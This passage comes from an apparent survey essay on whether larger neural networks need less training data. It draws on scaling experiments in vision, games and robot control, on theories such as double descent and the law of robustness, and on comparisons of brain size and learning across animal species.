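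Branwen rates the idea 10 out of 10 for importance but marks his confidence in it as "unlikely". One critic in the discussion argued that massive overparameterisation isn't needed to find solutions that generalise, because a network with properly tuned weight decay learns them smoothly, without memorising first. Another participant replied that this doesn't follow, because smooth learning in small networks leaves open whether huge ones learn better. A third raised Patel's observation that language models remain slow learners after their initial training, needing perhaps a hundred times as much instruction as a person to pick up a new programming language, a gap that a better starting point cannot explain.

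The small-data experiments are mixed evidence for Branwen's view. They support him on regularisation, since larger networks needed heavier weight decay and increasing their size without it hurt performance. Mandal and colleagues' cycles of high learning rates, which resemble the schedule Branwen suggests, also helped. But in the Stanford search, the best learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001 as networks grew, and the loss improved smoothly, with no late jump. The critic's account of gradual learning fits those runs better than catapulting does.

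None of them comes close to the regime Branwen means. The first Slowrun network had 27 parameters per distinct token, whereas a person has about 750,000 synapses per word. He suggests training networks of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps at high, cycling learning rates, and testing them on arithmetic, small images and adversarial examples. The amount of computation alone does not rule out even the full-sized version. One pass of a 100-trillion-parameter network over 200 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is less than half of what GPT-3 took in 2020. Memory is a harder problem, since the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each. Nobody has published such a run.

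## Experiments in vision and game playing

Researchers have measured the effect of network size most carefully in text, but people learn much of what they know by looking and acting. Experiments with photographs, video, games and simulated robots test whether larger networks also need less experience in these settings. Some limit the network to about as much experience as a person gets.

### Photographs and everyday video

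Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, first trained networks on photographs without labels, using a training signal that comes from the pictures themselves (self-supervised learning). They then adjusted the networks using a small number of labelled pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The fewer labels they used, the more a bigger network helped. They found this surprising, because a big network could easily memorise a handful of labels. They guess that a bigger network learns more general features from the unlabelled pictures, so more of those features are useful later.

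A child similarly sees a great deal but hears few things named. However, the larger networks needed fewer labels, not fewer pictures, since networks of every size learned from plenty of unlabelled ones. Chen and colleagues could also transfer the learned skill to a smaller network. As with the Stanford ensembles, the extra parameters seem to matter more for learning than for using what the network has learned.

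Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, also limited the training pictures to video that resembles what a person sees. He estimated that networks would need a million to a billion years of this video to recognise ImageNet objects as well as people do. He increased only the amount of video, and kept the network and the pictures small.

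Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, increased all three together. He used 4,971 hours of long, continuous video, sampled at one frame a second. Nearly three-quarters came from head-mounted cameras worn during everyday activities, 636 hours were films, and 498 hours came from cameras on three young children. He trained networks of 22 million to 633 million parameters on samples ranging from half an hour to the whole collection. During training, 80 percent of each frame was hidden and the network had to fill in the hidden part.

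Orhan then trained each network on labelled pictures from ImageNet, using either about 1 percent of the training set (13,000 pictures) or 2 percent. He measured how often the right label for a new picture was among the network's five best guesses, which people achieve at least 90 percent of the time. To project beyond his largest run, he fitted a formula to the results of 78 trained networks. The formula multiplies three terms, which grow with the logarithms of the hours of video, the number of parameters and the number of pixels.

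| Case | Video | Parameters | Picture size in pixels | Accuracy, 1% of labels | Accuracy, 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network trained | 0.6 years | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Everything doubled (projected) | 1.2 years | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Everything quadrupled (projected) | 2.3 years | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

These are years of round-the-clock video. The 2.3 years come to 20,000 hours, about what a five-year-old has seen while awake.

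On a harder test, with pictures altered to look unlike ordinary photographs, people average 72.3 percent. The largest network scored 39.0 percent with the extra labels. Orhan projects 70.6 percent if everything grows 25-fold, to 15.8 billion parameters and 14.2 years of video, and considers this roughly human-level. A person awake 16 hours a day would need about 21 years to see that much video. If the network gets only the few practice pictures that the human participants had, the projection falls to 45.0 percent.

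Scaling everything together appears to cut the video needed by a factor of at least 400,000. For the smallest network on small pictures, the 2023 fits still imply 1 million to 100 million years of video. A network over 100 times larger, seeing 18 times as many pixels, would need 2.3 years. No experiment on text shows a reduction close to this. But the small network, like the 8-billion-parameter language model trained on 15 trillion tokens, has so little capacity that more data barely helps, so extrapolating its progress gives an absurdly long training time. Part of the reduction also comes from the sharper pictures, and the projections don't separate that from the effect of network size.

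The projected network is still tiny compared with a brain. Orhan estimates that human vision uses about 100 trillion synapses, 40,000 times the 2.5 billion parameters in the table. His estimate is probably too high, because he assumes 10,000 synapses per neuron and most of the brain's neurons have only a handful. But even a tenth of the cortex's 150 trillion synapses would be 6,000 times the network's parameter count. If the projection is right, a network can learn to recognise objects from a childhood's worth of video with ordinary methods and far fewer connections than a brain has.

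The projection could easily be wrong, though. The formula has no upper limit, so one more doubling of everything would push the predicted accuracy above 100 percent. Orhan tried two other formulas and got broadly similar results. The projection reaches human accuracy only with the more generous number of labels. Naming objects is also a small part of what people learn to do with their eyes.

### A scaling law for games

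In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment such as a video game, and training adjusts its network to make actions that led to reward more likely. Researchers usually measure data in interactions, single steps in which the agent observes the game and acts.

Game scores don't improve as smoothly as the loss on text. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach a score of 5 or 10, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, got around this by measuring an agent's performance as the smallest amount of computation with which any size of network reaches the same score. They call this intrinsic performance, I, and fitted it with

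I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions. The right-hand side has the same form as the sum in Kaplan and colleagues' formula, with interactions in place of tokens, so the algebra that gave the ceiling on the token saving works here too.

Hilton and colleagues tested three games from the Procgen collection with networks of about 19,000 to 10 million parameters, and a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 with networks of up to 134 million. The table uses their fitted constants to calculate how many fewer interactions a larger network would need to perform as well as the starting network. Each starting network has the balance of size and experience that makes the best use of computation. The Procgen games have two values because they have an easy and a hard mode.

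| Task | Saving from a network 10 times larger | Saving from unlimited size |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, easy and hard | 2.8-fold and 2.3-fold | 3.8-fold and 2.7-fold |
| StarPilot, easy and hard | 3.1-fold and 2.9-fold | 5.8-fold and 4.3-fold |
| FruitBot, easy and hard | 3.0-fold and 3.1-fold | 4.3-fold and 4.8-fold |
| Dota 2 | about 3.6-fold | about 12-fold |
| Text, corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

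A tenfold larger network saves about as much data in games as in text, or somewhat less. A network of unlimited size would save less than in text on all three Procgen games and more on Dota 2. The Dota 2 row is the least certain, because it uses one of several competing fits to a single set of runs. All the constants for games are rough, and Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on exact values. They compared snapshots from long training runs instead of planning a separate run for each budget, the same shortcut that biased Kaplan and colleagues' results.

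They also compared people with the law's prediction for an infinitely wide network. In the hard mode of StarPilot, such a network would match the final score of their largest network after about half as many interactions. It would still need 18 million interactions to reach a score of 20, about 10,000 times as many as a person needs. A person can reach that score after a few rounds when the game runs at three frames a second. For Dota 2, they roughly estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play as well as an infinitely wide network does after 5 billion interactions, a gap of 100-fold to 1,000-fold.

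They don't extrapolate to the size of the brain, and don't need to, because under their law no finite network can do better than an infinite one. These comparisons are unfair to the networks, which had to learn to see from scratch, while the person already knew how. Dota 2 is a fairer case because the agent receives a structured description of the game instead of raw images. Even there, unlimited size leaves at least a hundredfold gap in sample efficiency, which prior experience or a better method would have to explain.

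The task also affects how much data an agent needs, mostly independently of the network's size. To make the best use of computation, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on a toy game of labelling handwritten digits. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the delay between an action and its reward accounts for much of this difference. When they lengthened the delay in the digit game, the number of interactions needed rose roughly linearly. A learner that could better identify which action earned a reward could therefore need much less data at any size.

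### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100K benchmark limits an agent to about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games, the same amount of practice a professional tester had before researchers recorded the human scores. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) used it in *Bigger, Better, Faster* to study how to enlarge networks when experience is scarce.

"Bigger, Better, Faster" widened the network of an existing agent, SR-SPR, and found that its performance peaked at one to two times the standard width and then collapsed. The paper's own agent, BBF, kept improving up to four times the standard width, which gives most layers about sixteen times as many connections, and then levelled off. BBF reached a human-level score with about a fifth of the experience that SR-SPR needed, and at most a sixteenth of that needed by DQN, the agent that made Atari a standard test in 2015. Network size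 was only one of several changes that together produced the fivefold gain.

BBF differs from SR-SPR in several other ways, and the most important seem to be safeguards against overfitting. Both agents reuse their stored experience many times, which tends to make networks fit their earliest experience too closely. SR-SPR already dealt with this by regularly resetting the last layers to random values and moving the earlier layers a fifth of the way towards random values, after which the agent relearns from its stored games. In BBF, Schwarzer and colleagues moved the earlier layers halfway, possibly because larger networks need more regularisation. They also added weight decay, which helped more the more the agent reused its experience.

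Two other parts of the method were essential for the larger network. BBF is trained to predict its own future internal representations of the game, a self-supervised task inherited from SR-SPR, and performance fell substantially without it. BBF also learns from the estimates of a target network, which is a slowly changing copy of its own network. Several earlier agents had left out the target network as unnecessary, but it became critical with a large network.

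Parameter count was a poor guide to performance even within this study. At every width, the older type of network had about 50 percent more parameters than the newer one but performed worse. Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that scale "is not enough on its own".

BBF's score is the average over the middle half of its runs, so the hardest games count for little. No agent had reached human level on all 26 games without far more than two hours of play. Even so, BBF learned from scratch to reach a typical human score in the same playing time as the human tester, with a network far smaller than a brain. EfficientZero, the agent that had reached human level on this benchmark earlier, plans with a learned model of the game.

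### DreamerV3

Increasing network size caused much less trouble in DreamerV3, an agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). *Nature* published the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. It then trains a second network to choose actions, using only sequences that the world model generates.

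Hafner and colleagues trained agents of six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on Crafter, a simplified survival game, and on a task in a three-dimensional maze. With the same settings for every size, larger agents scored higher and needed fewer interactions. The paper shows this reduction in learning curves but doesn't give a figure for it. Updating the network more often for each interaction further reduced the data needed.

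The agent works this reliably only because of several techniques that keep training stable. One rescales rewards so that the same settings work whether a game gives out points in ones or in thousands. When Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time, average performance fell each time. They also found that DreamerV3 depends mostly on the world model's task of reconstructing what it sees, whereas most earlier agents depended mainly on reward.

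DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a staged series of lessons. All the agents that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million interactions, about 1,400 hours of play. This count covers only real play. Byrnes objects to leaving out imagined play, much as he objects to leaving out repeated passes over text. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trained on 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games and played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learned.

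### Robot control

Agents that control simulated robots were for a long time among the hardest to enlarge. According to *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adding parameters in reinforcement learning still tends to make performance worse unless something else changes too. Researchers have found several changes that help:

- BRO and SimBa, two agents with deeper networks, use layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, and residual connections, which let a signal skip past layers.
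- Some agents contain a soft mixture of experts, a set of small sub-networks that each process their own weighted blend of the input.
- Others predict which range a future reward will fall in, instead of predicting a single number.
- Another approach removes the weakest connections during training, which helps when the network is very wide.

*Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a similar result for spectral normalisation, which limits how much a small change in a network's input can change its output. Larger networks with this limit on the part that estimates future reward outperformed standard agents at simulated control tasks. The survey also covers work from 2020 in which a larger internal description of the robot's state, learned partly by predicting what comes next, improved sample efficiency.

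*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared dense SimBa networks, which have all their possible connections, with sparse ones, which lack many of them, on hard simulated control tasks. With the right degree of sparsity, networks kept improving beyond the size at which the dense ones stopped, and used their parameters more efficiently. Most pairs of neurons in a brain also have no direct connection, so sparse networks are more comparable to the brain than dense ones, though they are still far smaller.

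### Why enlargement fails without other changes

A language model trains on fixed text, whereas an agent's actions affect the data it learns from. Many agents also learn from their own estimates of future reward, so a larger network can fit its own early mistakes more closely. This would explain why normalisation, resets and target networks help, and why larger networks cause fewer problems when most of the learning comes from predicting observations, as in DreamerV3. It would also explain part of the difference from language models, which usually improve with size when trained on plenty of data, with few other changes.

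Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found that a bigger network can also do worse for a different reason. They trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game in which the player explores dungeons and fights enemies. In both games, the best network size grew smoothly with the computing budget, roughly as the budget to the power of 0.43 or 0.44. This law predicted the best size well at ten times the largest budget used to fit it. But over one range of Craftax budgets, a smaller network beat a larger one that was ahead at both a lower budget and higher ones.

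During that stretch, the agents were learning to enter the dungeon and forgetting how to fight, which had earned them most of their early reward. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an agent swapping one skill for another doesn't need extra capacity, so the smaller network benefits from the extra play it gets for the same computation. They doubt that a single scaling law can cover every environment. The comparison holds computation fixed, so it doesn't show that the larger network would have done worse with the same amount of play.

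Zheng and colleagues' best Craftax agent raised the record from 20.6 to 54.0 percent of the maximum score, but it used 135 billion frames of play, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent. Like Hoffmann and colleagues in their work on text, they were looking for the best way to use computation, and most of the increase went into more data.

How much data a larger network saves therefore depends on the training method. Widening SR-SPR without other changes made it worse, while the same widening helped BBF, so no fixed share of BBF's improvement can be attributed to size. Similarly, networks trained repeatedly on a small text data set needed heavier weight decay, but there poor settings usually reduced the benefit of size instead of reversing it. A brain with 150 trillion synapses would presumably also need a way of learning that keeps so many connections from hurting its performance.

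No one has trained a reinforcement learning agent at anything near that size. In the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the post's author gives about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a successor to EfficientZero, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. This much memory could hold about 32 trillion parameters at low precision, 80,000 times as many as the largest DreamerV3 agent has. Byrnes doubts that any existing general algorithm could learn to drive as a teenager does, even after 18 years of preparation with games, videos and books, and thinks companies would already have used one if it existed.

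## Theories of why a larger network needs less data

Classical statistics predicts that a network will get worse if it grows too much, as some of the game-playing agents did. A model with too few parameters can't represent the pattern in the data, while one with too many can also fit the accidents of its sample, such as a mislabelled photograph. As the model grows, its error on new data should therefore fall and then rise, tracing a U. A brain with hundreds of thousands of synapses for every word it hears would be far up the right-hand side of the U, so it should memorise sentences and never learn the language.

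### The second descent

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) that the U-shaped curve of test error against model size is only the first part of a longer curve. Error peaks at about the size where the model can just fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows, a pattern they called double descent. At the peak, essentially one setting of the parameters fits every example, and its predictions may swing wildly between examples. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to end at a smoother one.

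*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back about three decades before Belkin's work and notes that it also occurs in models other than neural networks, including linear ones. It adds that past the peak in test error, larger models can fit the training data about equally well while being more compressible, meaning that what they have learned can be described more briefly. A shorter description has less room for chance patterns in the sample, which is one explanation of why extra parameters can help.

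Preetum Nakkiran's *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) reports that he and his colleagues had already found double descent in modern deep networks. They had also found that extra training data can increase the error of a network of fixed size, because the network may only barely be able to fit the larger data set. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the peak in error with image networks trained on photographs, 15 percent of which were deliberately mislabeled. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that wrong labels make the peak more prominent and that stopping training early makes it less prominent.

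*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that the peak has little practical importance because ordinary training methods usually prevent it. The peak generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, including those of Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues, but those studies used plentiful text. The Stanford team's largest networks got worse when trained on little text with ordinary settings. Double descent suggests that still larger networks might have improved again, whereas the formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* implies that they would have kept getting worse. Nobody has trained networks large enough to settle this.

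### More features are better

*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) analyses random-feature regression, a simplified network model whose expected error can be calculated. The connections into the network's units are random and never change, so each unit computes a fixed feature of the input. Training adjusts only the connections from these features to the output. A ridge penalty discourages large output connections, much as weight decay does.

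Their main theorem covers a network with k features trained on n examples, with the ridge penalty tuned for each n and k. Increasing either n or k never raises the expected error on new data, and it strictly lowers the error if the task contains anything the network can learn. The best network therefore has infinitely many features. Nakkiran and colleagues had already proved that extra features help in the special case where the inputs vary equally in every direction. With the right regularisation, the double-descent peak disappears.

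Suppose a task consists of 100 unrelated, equally important patterns, and a network is equally sensitive to all of them. It trains on 50 examples with slightly noisy answers. A network that has learned nothing has an error of 1.1, and one that has learned everything has an error of 0.1, which comes entirely from the noise. Simon and colleagues' formulas then give these values.

| Features | Error without regularisation | Error with the best regularisation | Examples an unlimited network needs to match the third column |
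|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.70 | 1.03 | 8 |
| 50 | no finite limit | 0.97 | 15 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 0.87 | 25 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 47 |
| unlimited | 0.70 | 0.67 | 50 |

In the second column, the error peaks where the number of features equals the number of examples. The column also shows the effect Nakkiran found, that more data can increase the error. With 50 features and no regularisation, the network's error is 1.73 after 25 examples and far higher after 50. The third column has no peak, and every extra feature lowers the error.

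The last column gives the saving that the size explanation relies on. An unlimited network needs about a sixth as many examples as a 25-feature network, half as many as a 100-feature network, and almost as many as a 1,000-feature network. In the fitted laws for language, the saving also depends on the size of the smaller network.

### The floor at infinite size

Simon and colleagues explain the limit with what they call learnability, the degree to which the network has captured a pattern, from 0 to 1. Summed over all patterns, learnability can't exceed the number of features or the number of examples, whichever is smaller. A network with 25 features can learn the equivalent of at most 25 complete patterns, however much data it is trained on. With unlimited features and 50 examples, the limit is 50.

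Once features greatly outnumber examples, only more data or a better match between the task and the network's prior can lower the error much further. The prior here means the patterns the network is most sensitive to before training. In the example, the error of the network with unlimited features falls from 0.67 with 50 examples to 0.37 with 100 and 0.18 with 200. If only 10 of the 100 patterns mattered and the network responded only to those 10, its error after 50 examples would be 0.12. The original network, equally sensitive to all 100 patterns, would need 500 examples to do as well, even with unlimited features.

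A good prior therefore saves ten times as much data here, and adding features could not replace it. Simon and colleagues suggest thinking of a large network as an approximation to an ideal network of infinite size. More parameters improve the approximation, but the ideal network still has a prior that suits only some tasks.

This theory supports the claim that the benefit of size continues up to the size of the brain, since extra features never hurt at any size. But it is evidence against the data saving being large enough to explain human sample efficiency, because a network that already has plenty of parameters for its data has little left to gain. The Stanford team's loss floor looks similar to this limit, and the ceiling calculated from the fitted laws has the same cause.

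The theory depends on several simplifications. Only the output layer learns, the examples are independent of each other, and the error is a squared difference, unlike the loss of a language model. Simon and colleagues also treat the features as normally distributed. Their derivation of the error formulas isn't fully rigorous, but the formulas closely matched experiments, including some with only 256 training examples from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The theorem also assumes the best ridge penalty is used at every network size, so it doesn't cover a huge network trained with badly chosen settings.

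A second result is that when noise is low and the task suits the prior, a network should fit its training data almost perfectly, with hardly any regularisation. Simon and colleagues found this on three image collections, including the handwritten digits that Hinton's oversized network learned. When they added wrong labels, some regularisation became necessary. Text is noisy in this sense, because even a perfect reader often couldn't guess the next word. That may be why large networks trained on little text needed such heavy weight decay.

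### Networks that learn their own features

Real networks also adjust their internal connections, so their features change to suit the task. Theorists call this feature learning. Its main advantage over the random-feature model is that error falls faster with training.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, built a model that includes feature learning but is still simple enough to solve. Their earlier paper, *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), had used random features, and real networks improved faster than it predicted. For hard tasks, leaving out constants, the new model gives

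L ≈ t^(−χ) + N^(−αβ)

N is the number of parameters, and t is the number of training steps, which also measures the amount of data because every step uses fresh examples. The exponent β describes how well the task suits the untrained network, and a task is hard if β is below 1. The exponent α, which is above 1, describes how quickly the untrained network's sensitivity fades from its strongest patterns to its weaker ones. Without feature learning, χ equals β. Feature learning raises χ on hard tasks to 2β/(1+β), which is nearly double when β is small.

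For example, if β is 0.5, χ is 0.5 without feature learning and 0.67 with it. Cutting the training term to a tenth takes 100 times as much data without feature learning and 32 times as much with it. On easier tasks, feature learning can lower the error but doesn't change the exponent.

The size exponent, αβ, is the same with or without feature learning. In the model, a network with N parameters can capture at most its N strongest patterns, and feature learning only changes how quickly it captures them. A larger network can eventually reach a lower error, but the learning method determines how fast the error falls with data. These theories would give much support to the size explanation only if size itself increased χ, which it doesn't in this model.

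The formula adds a size term to a training term, so we can calculate the largest possible saving the same way as with the fitted laws. The example here is a network that divides its computation optimally between size and training, with α = 1.5.

| Task difficulty | Saving from unlimited size, fixed features | Saving from unlimited size, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 2.8-fold | 2.6-fold |
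| β = 0.1 (much harder) | about 165-fold | about 80-fold |

Theory alone therefore doesn't limit the saving to about tenfold. On a very hard task, extra data helps so slowly that greater size could replace much of it. The tighter limit for language comes from measured exponents of about 0.35. In both rows of the table, size saves less data when learning is better, so a brain with an especially good learning method would gain less from its size.

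Bordelon and colleagues tested their predictions on deeper networks than the theory covers. The predicted rates matched those of networks trained on curves of varying difficulty and on handwritten digits. Networks trained on photographs eventually improved faster than predicted. The theory assumes a simple training method and squared error, and treats learned features as mixtures of the features present at the start. It doesn't support the claim that the data saving continues to brain size, or that it is large enough to explain human sample efficiency.

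A brain-sized artificial network might not learn features at all if its designers scaled it up carelessly. Under one common way of setting the starting connection strengths and the learning rate, features change less during training as the network gets wider, until an infinitely wide network behaves like a random-feature model. Other ways of setting them preserve feature learning at any width. This is another reason to doubt extrapolations from small networks if they don't include a rule for how the training settings should change with size.

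*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) uses rough scaling arguments to predict how many examples a network needs before useful features form. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives smooth learning curves from many sudden steps, as the network learns features one after another. This result holds in the limit of infinite width, where the rate depends on the structure of the data. A smooth average could therefore hide abrupt individual gains, but it could not hide the single late jump in overall performance that Branwen's catapulting proposal predicts.

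### Fitting the data smoothly

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gives a different reason for having far more parameters than data. Simply fitting n data points takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly, so that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output, takes about n × d, where d is the number of dimensions of the input. For a picture, d could be as high as the number of pixels. The steepness of a network with p parameters that fits noisy data closely must be at least roughly

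√(n × d / p)

The proof starts with a single smooth function chosen before seeing the data. In many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, a property called isoperimetry. It is therefore extremely unlikely to match the random noise in even one example, and the probability that it matches the noise in all n examples is roughly e^(−nd/L²), where L is the function's steepness. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

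Bubeck and Sellke compare this law with earlier experiments on handwritten digits, although they call the comparison "highly speculative". The digit images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, perhaps 15 to 150. For 60,000 images, the law therefore requires roughly one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, the accuracy of networks trained to resist small image changes designed to fool them rose from about 10 percent to about 90 percent at 200,000 parameters, and reached 95 percent at 3 million. The old rule of one parameter per example gives about 60,000.

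For ImageNet, they estimate that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that researchers had trained to be robust had 100 million to a billion. That estimate assumes that a photograph varies in a thousand or more independent ways. They also cite an estimate of about 40 ways, which would require only about 560 million parameters.

The same arithmetic may explain why the brain is so large. By Hinton's count of eye fixations, a brain with 150 trillion synapses could fit a lifetime of them smoothly if each varied in no more than 15,000 independent ways. This would fit Branwen's view that people are hard to fool with adversarial examples because their brains are so large. Experiments on artificial networks also give some support to this view, since greater size has improved robustness more than ordinary accuracy.

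However, the law applies only to learners that fit their data closely enough to include the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that a network can avoid the requirement by stopping training once its error falls to the noise level. People forget nearly everything they look at, so a brain may never fit most of its fixations that closely. If so, it doesn't need 15,000 synapses for each one.

Robustness is also different from needing less data. A related result in the same paper guarantees that a smooth network's error on new data will be close to its error on the training data, within a margin that grows with L√(p/nd). The margin in the traditional guarantee grows with √(p/n), so the new guarantee allows smooth networks d times as many parameters. But the margin still grows with p, so a larger network gets a weaker guarantee. The theorem therefore gives some support to the idea that brain-sized networks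 can learn without overfitting, but doesn't show whether they need less data.

Its assumptions are fairly mild. The inputs must have the isoperimetry property, the answers must contain noise, and the parameters can't be arbitrarily large. Without some limit on size and precision, a single parameter with enough digits could encode any function. Synapses easily stay within such a limit because each has few distinguishable strengths. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) relaxes the condition on the inputs. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers, among other cases, data where each observation depends on the one before. Such data is closer to a person's stream of experience. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open.

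### Learning with noisy synapses

Some brain circuits resemble the random-feature model. In the cerebellum and in the mushroom body of the insect brain, relatively few cells send signals to a much larger layer, where each cell receives only a few inputs. *Frozen algorithms*, a review of how the brain's wiring helps it learn, describes how this expansion separates similar inputs so that later cells can learn to respond to them differently. If most learning happens at the connections leaving the large layer, as classical theories of the cerebellum assume, Simon and colleagues' theorem would apply to these circuits fairly directly, and the cerebellum's huge number of neurons would be useful even for simple skills. But real synapses are noisy, and the theorem does not include noise in the connections.

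Raman, Rotondo and O'Leary (2019), in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, studied how this noise changes the effect of size. They found that adding seemingly redundant neurons and connections can make a task easier to learn. A large circuit can use its extra connections either to produce more complex behaviour or to learn simple behaviour faster and more precisely. The second use is close to the size explanation of human sample efficiency.

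The strength of a synapse also fluctuates for reasons unrelated to learning. Every added connection brings more fluctuations, and beyond a certain circuit size these do more harm than the connection does good. Each task therefore has an optimal circuit size, and circuits above that size learn the task more slowly and perform it worse. Raman and colleagues suggest that this may limit the size of the brain as a whole.

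Such an optimum arises if, for example, a circuit's error is A/N + B × N, where N is its number of synapses, A/N is the error from having too few connections and B × N is the error from accumulated noise. The error is lowest when N is √(A/B), so making each synapse four times less noisy would only double the best size. The actual relationship is more complicated, but any version in which the noise keeps growing with N has a turning point.

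Of the theories here, this one most directly supports the idea that a brain could learn faster because it has more connections, but it also implies that the gain has a limit. It doesn't show whether the human brain is below, at or above the best size for a given skill, or how much experience the extra connections save. The best size also depends on the task, so a circuit large enough for language could be too large for a simpler skill. The loss of synapses during childhood would make sense if young brains start above their best size, though there are other possible explanations, such as saving energy.

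An artificial network's parameters stay fixed between updates, so this particular limit doesn't apply to it. In principle, it could keep improving with size beyond the point where a biological circuit would start to get worse, until its data and prior prevented further gains.

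## Evidence from brains of different sizes

If extra connections reduce the experience a learner needs, brains with more synapses should learn from fewer trials. Researchers can't test this by adding synapses to a brain, but they can compare species and people with different brain sizes. They can also study children who lose the use of half the brain through surgery, and how every child loses synapses while growing up.

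### Neuron counts and learning speed across species

Neuron counts vary about a hundred-million-fold between animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Part counted |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | about 100,000 | brain |
| Honeybee worker | about 810,000 | brain |
| Mouse | about 10 million | cortex |
| Macaque | about 1 billion | cortex |
| Raven | about 1.2 billion | the bird counterpart of the cortex |
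| African elephant | 5.6 billion | cortex |
| Human | 16 billion | cortex |
| Pilot whale | about 37 billion (disputed) | cortex |

*Why a Bigger Brain?*, a chapter on the principles of brain design, gives the figures for worms, mice and macaques, and *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives those for the two insects. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators counted the neurons of ravens, elephants and people. Another team counted the whale's neurons under a microscope, but Herculano-Houzel has argued that whales have far fewer than that count.

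Researchers have counted synapses in very few species. However, the density of synapses in the cortex varies much less between mammals than the density of neurons, so the total number of synapses should roughly follow the size of the cortex. An elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a person's and probably has more synapses. If synapse count alone determined sample efficiency, elephants should need less experience than people to learn, and there is no sign that they do. People have many more cortical neurons than elephants, but neuron count is the wrong measure for a comparison with AI, because a network's parameters correspond to connections between neurons.

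Comparisons among primates give the size explanation more support. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites Herculano-Houzel's description of the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, in which no one has found a major new mechanism. People learn far more than other primates, and size is the most obvious difference between the brains. But people also have language and teachers, which improve the data a child gets. Branwen finds that ability rises only gradually with brain size across species, since chimpanzees, whose brains are less than a third the size of a human's, often seem to rival some people in ingenuity.

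Simple learning takes few trials in almost any brain. A honeybee usually learns to put out its tongue at a smell after one to three pairings of the smell with sugar, and a rat will avoid a food after getting ill from it once. The psychologist Euan Macphail concluded in 1982 that nobody had shown a clear difference in intelligence between any nonhuman vertebrates, once differences in senses and motivation were taken into account. Linking a smell to sugar probably requires changes to few connections, so a larger brain would help little.

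Larger brains have a clearer advantage when animals can learn how to learn. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which always hid food. After a few hundred problems, the monkeys needed only one trial to learn a new one, choosing correctly about 97 percent of the time on the second trial. Rats and squirrels improved much less on similar series. Larger language models similarly make better use of examples in a prompt, and like the monkeys, they learn quickly only after a lot of earlier training. Rats did much better when experimenters used smells instead of objects, so the ranking of species also depends on the test.

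Testing closely related species on one task reduces this problem. For *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* (2021), Collado, Montaner and colleagues caught 120 wild bees of 16 species and gave each one seven training trials with a blue strip and a yellow strip, one dipped in sugar water and the other in plain water. In a final test without sugar, the bees chose the rewarded colour an estimated 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Species with heavier brains did better, but when the researchers allowed for body size, the effect was too uncertain to rule out zero.

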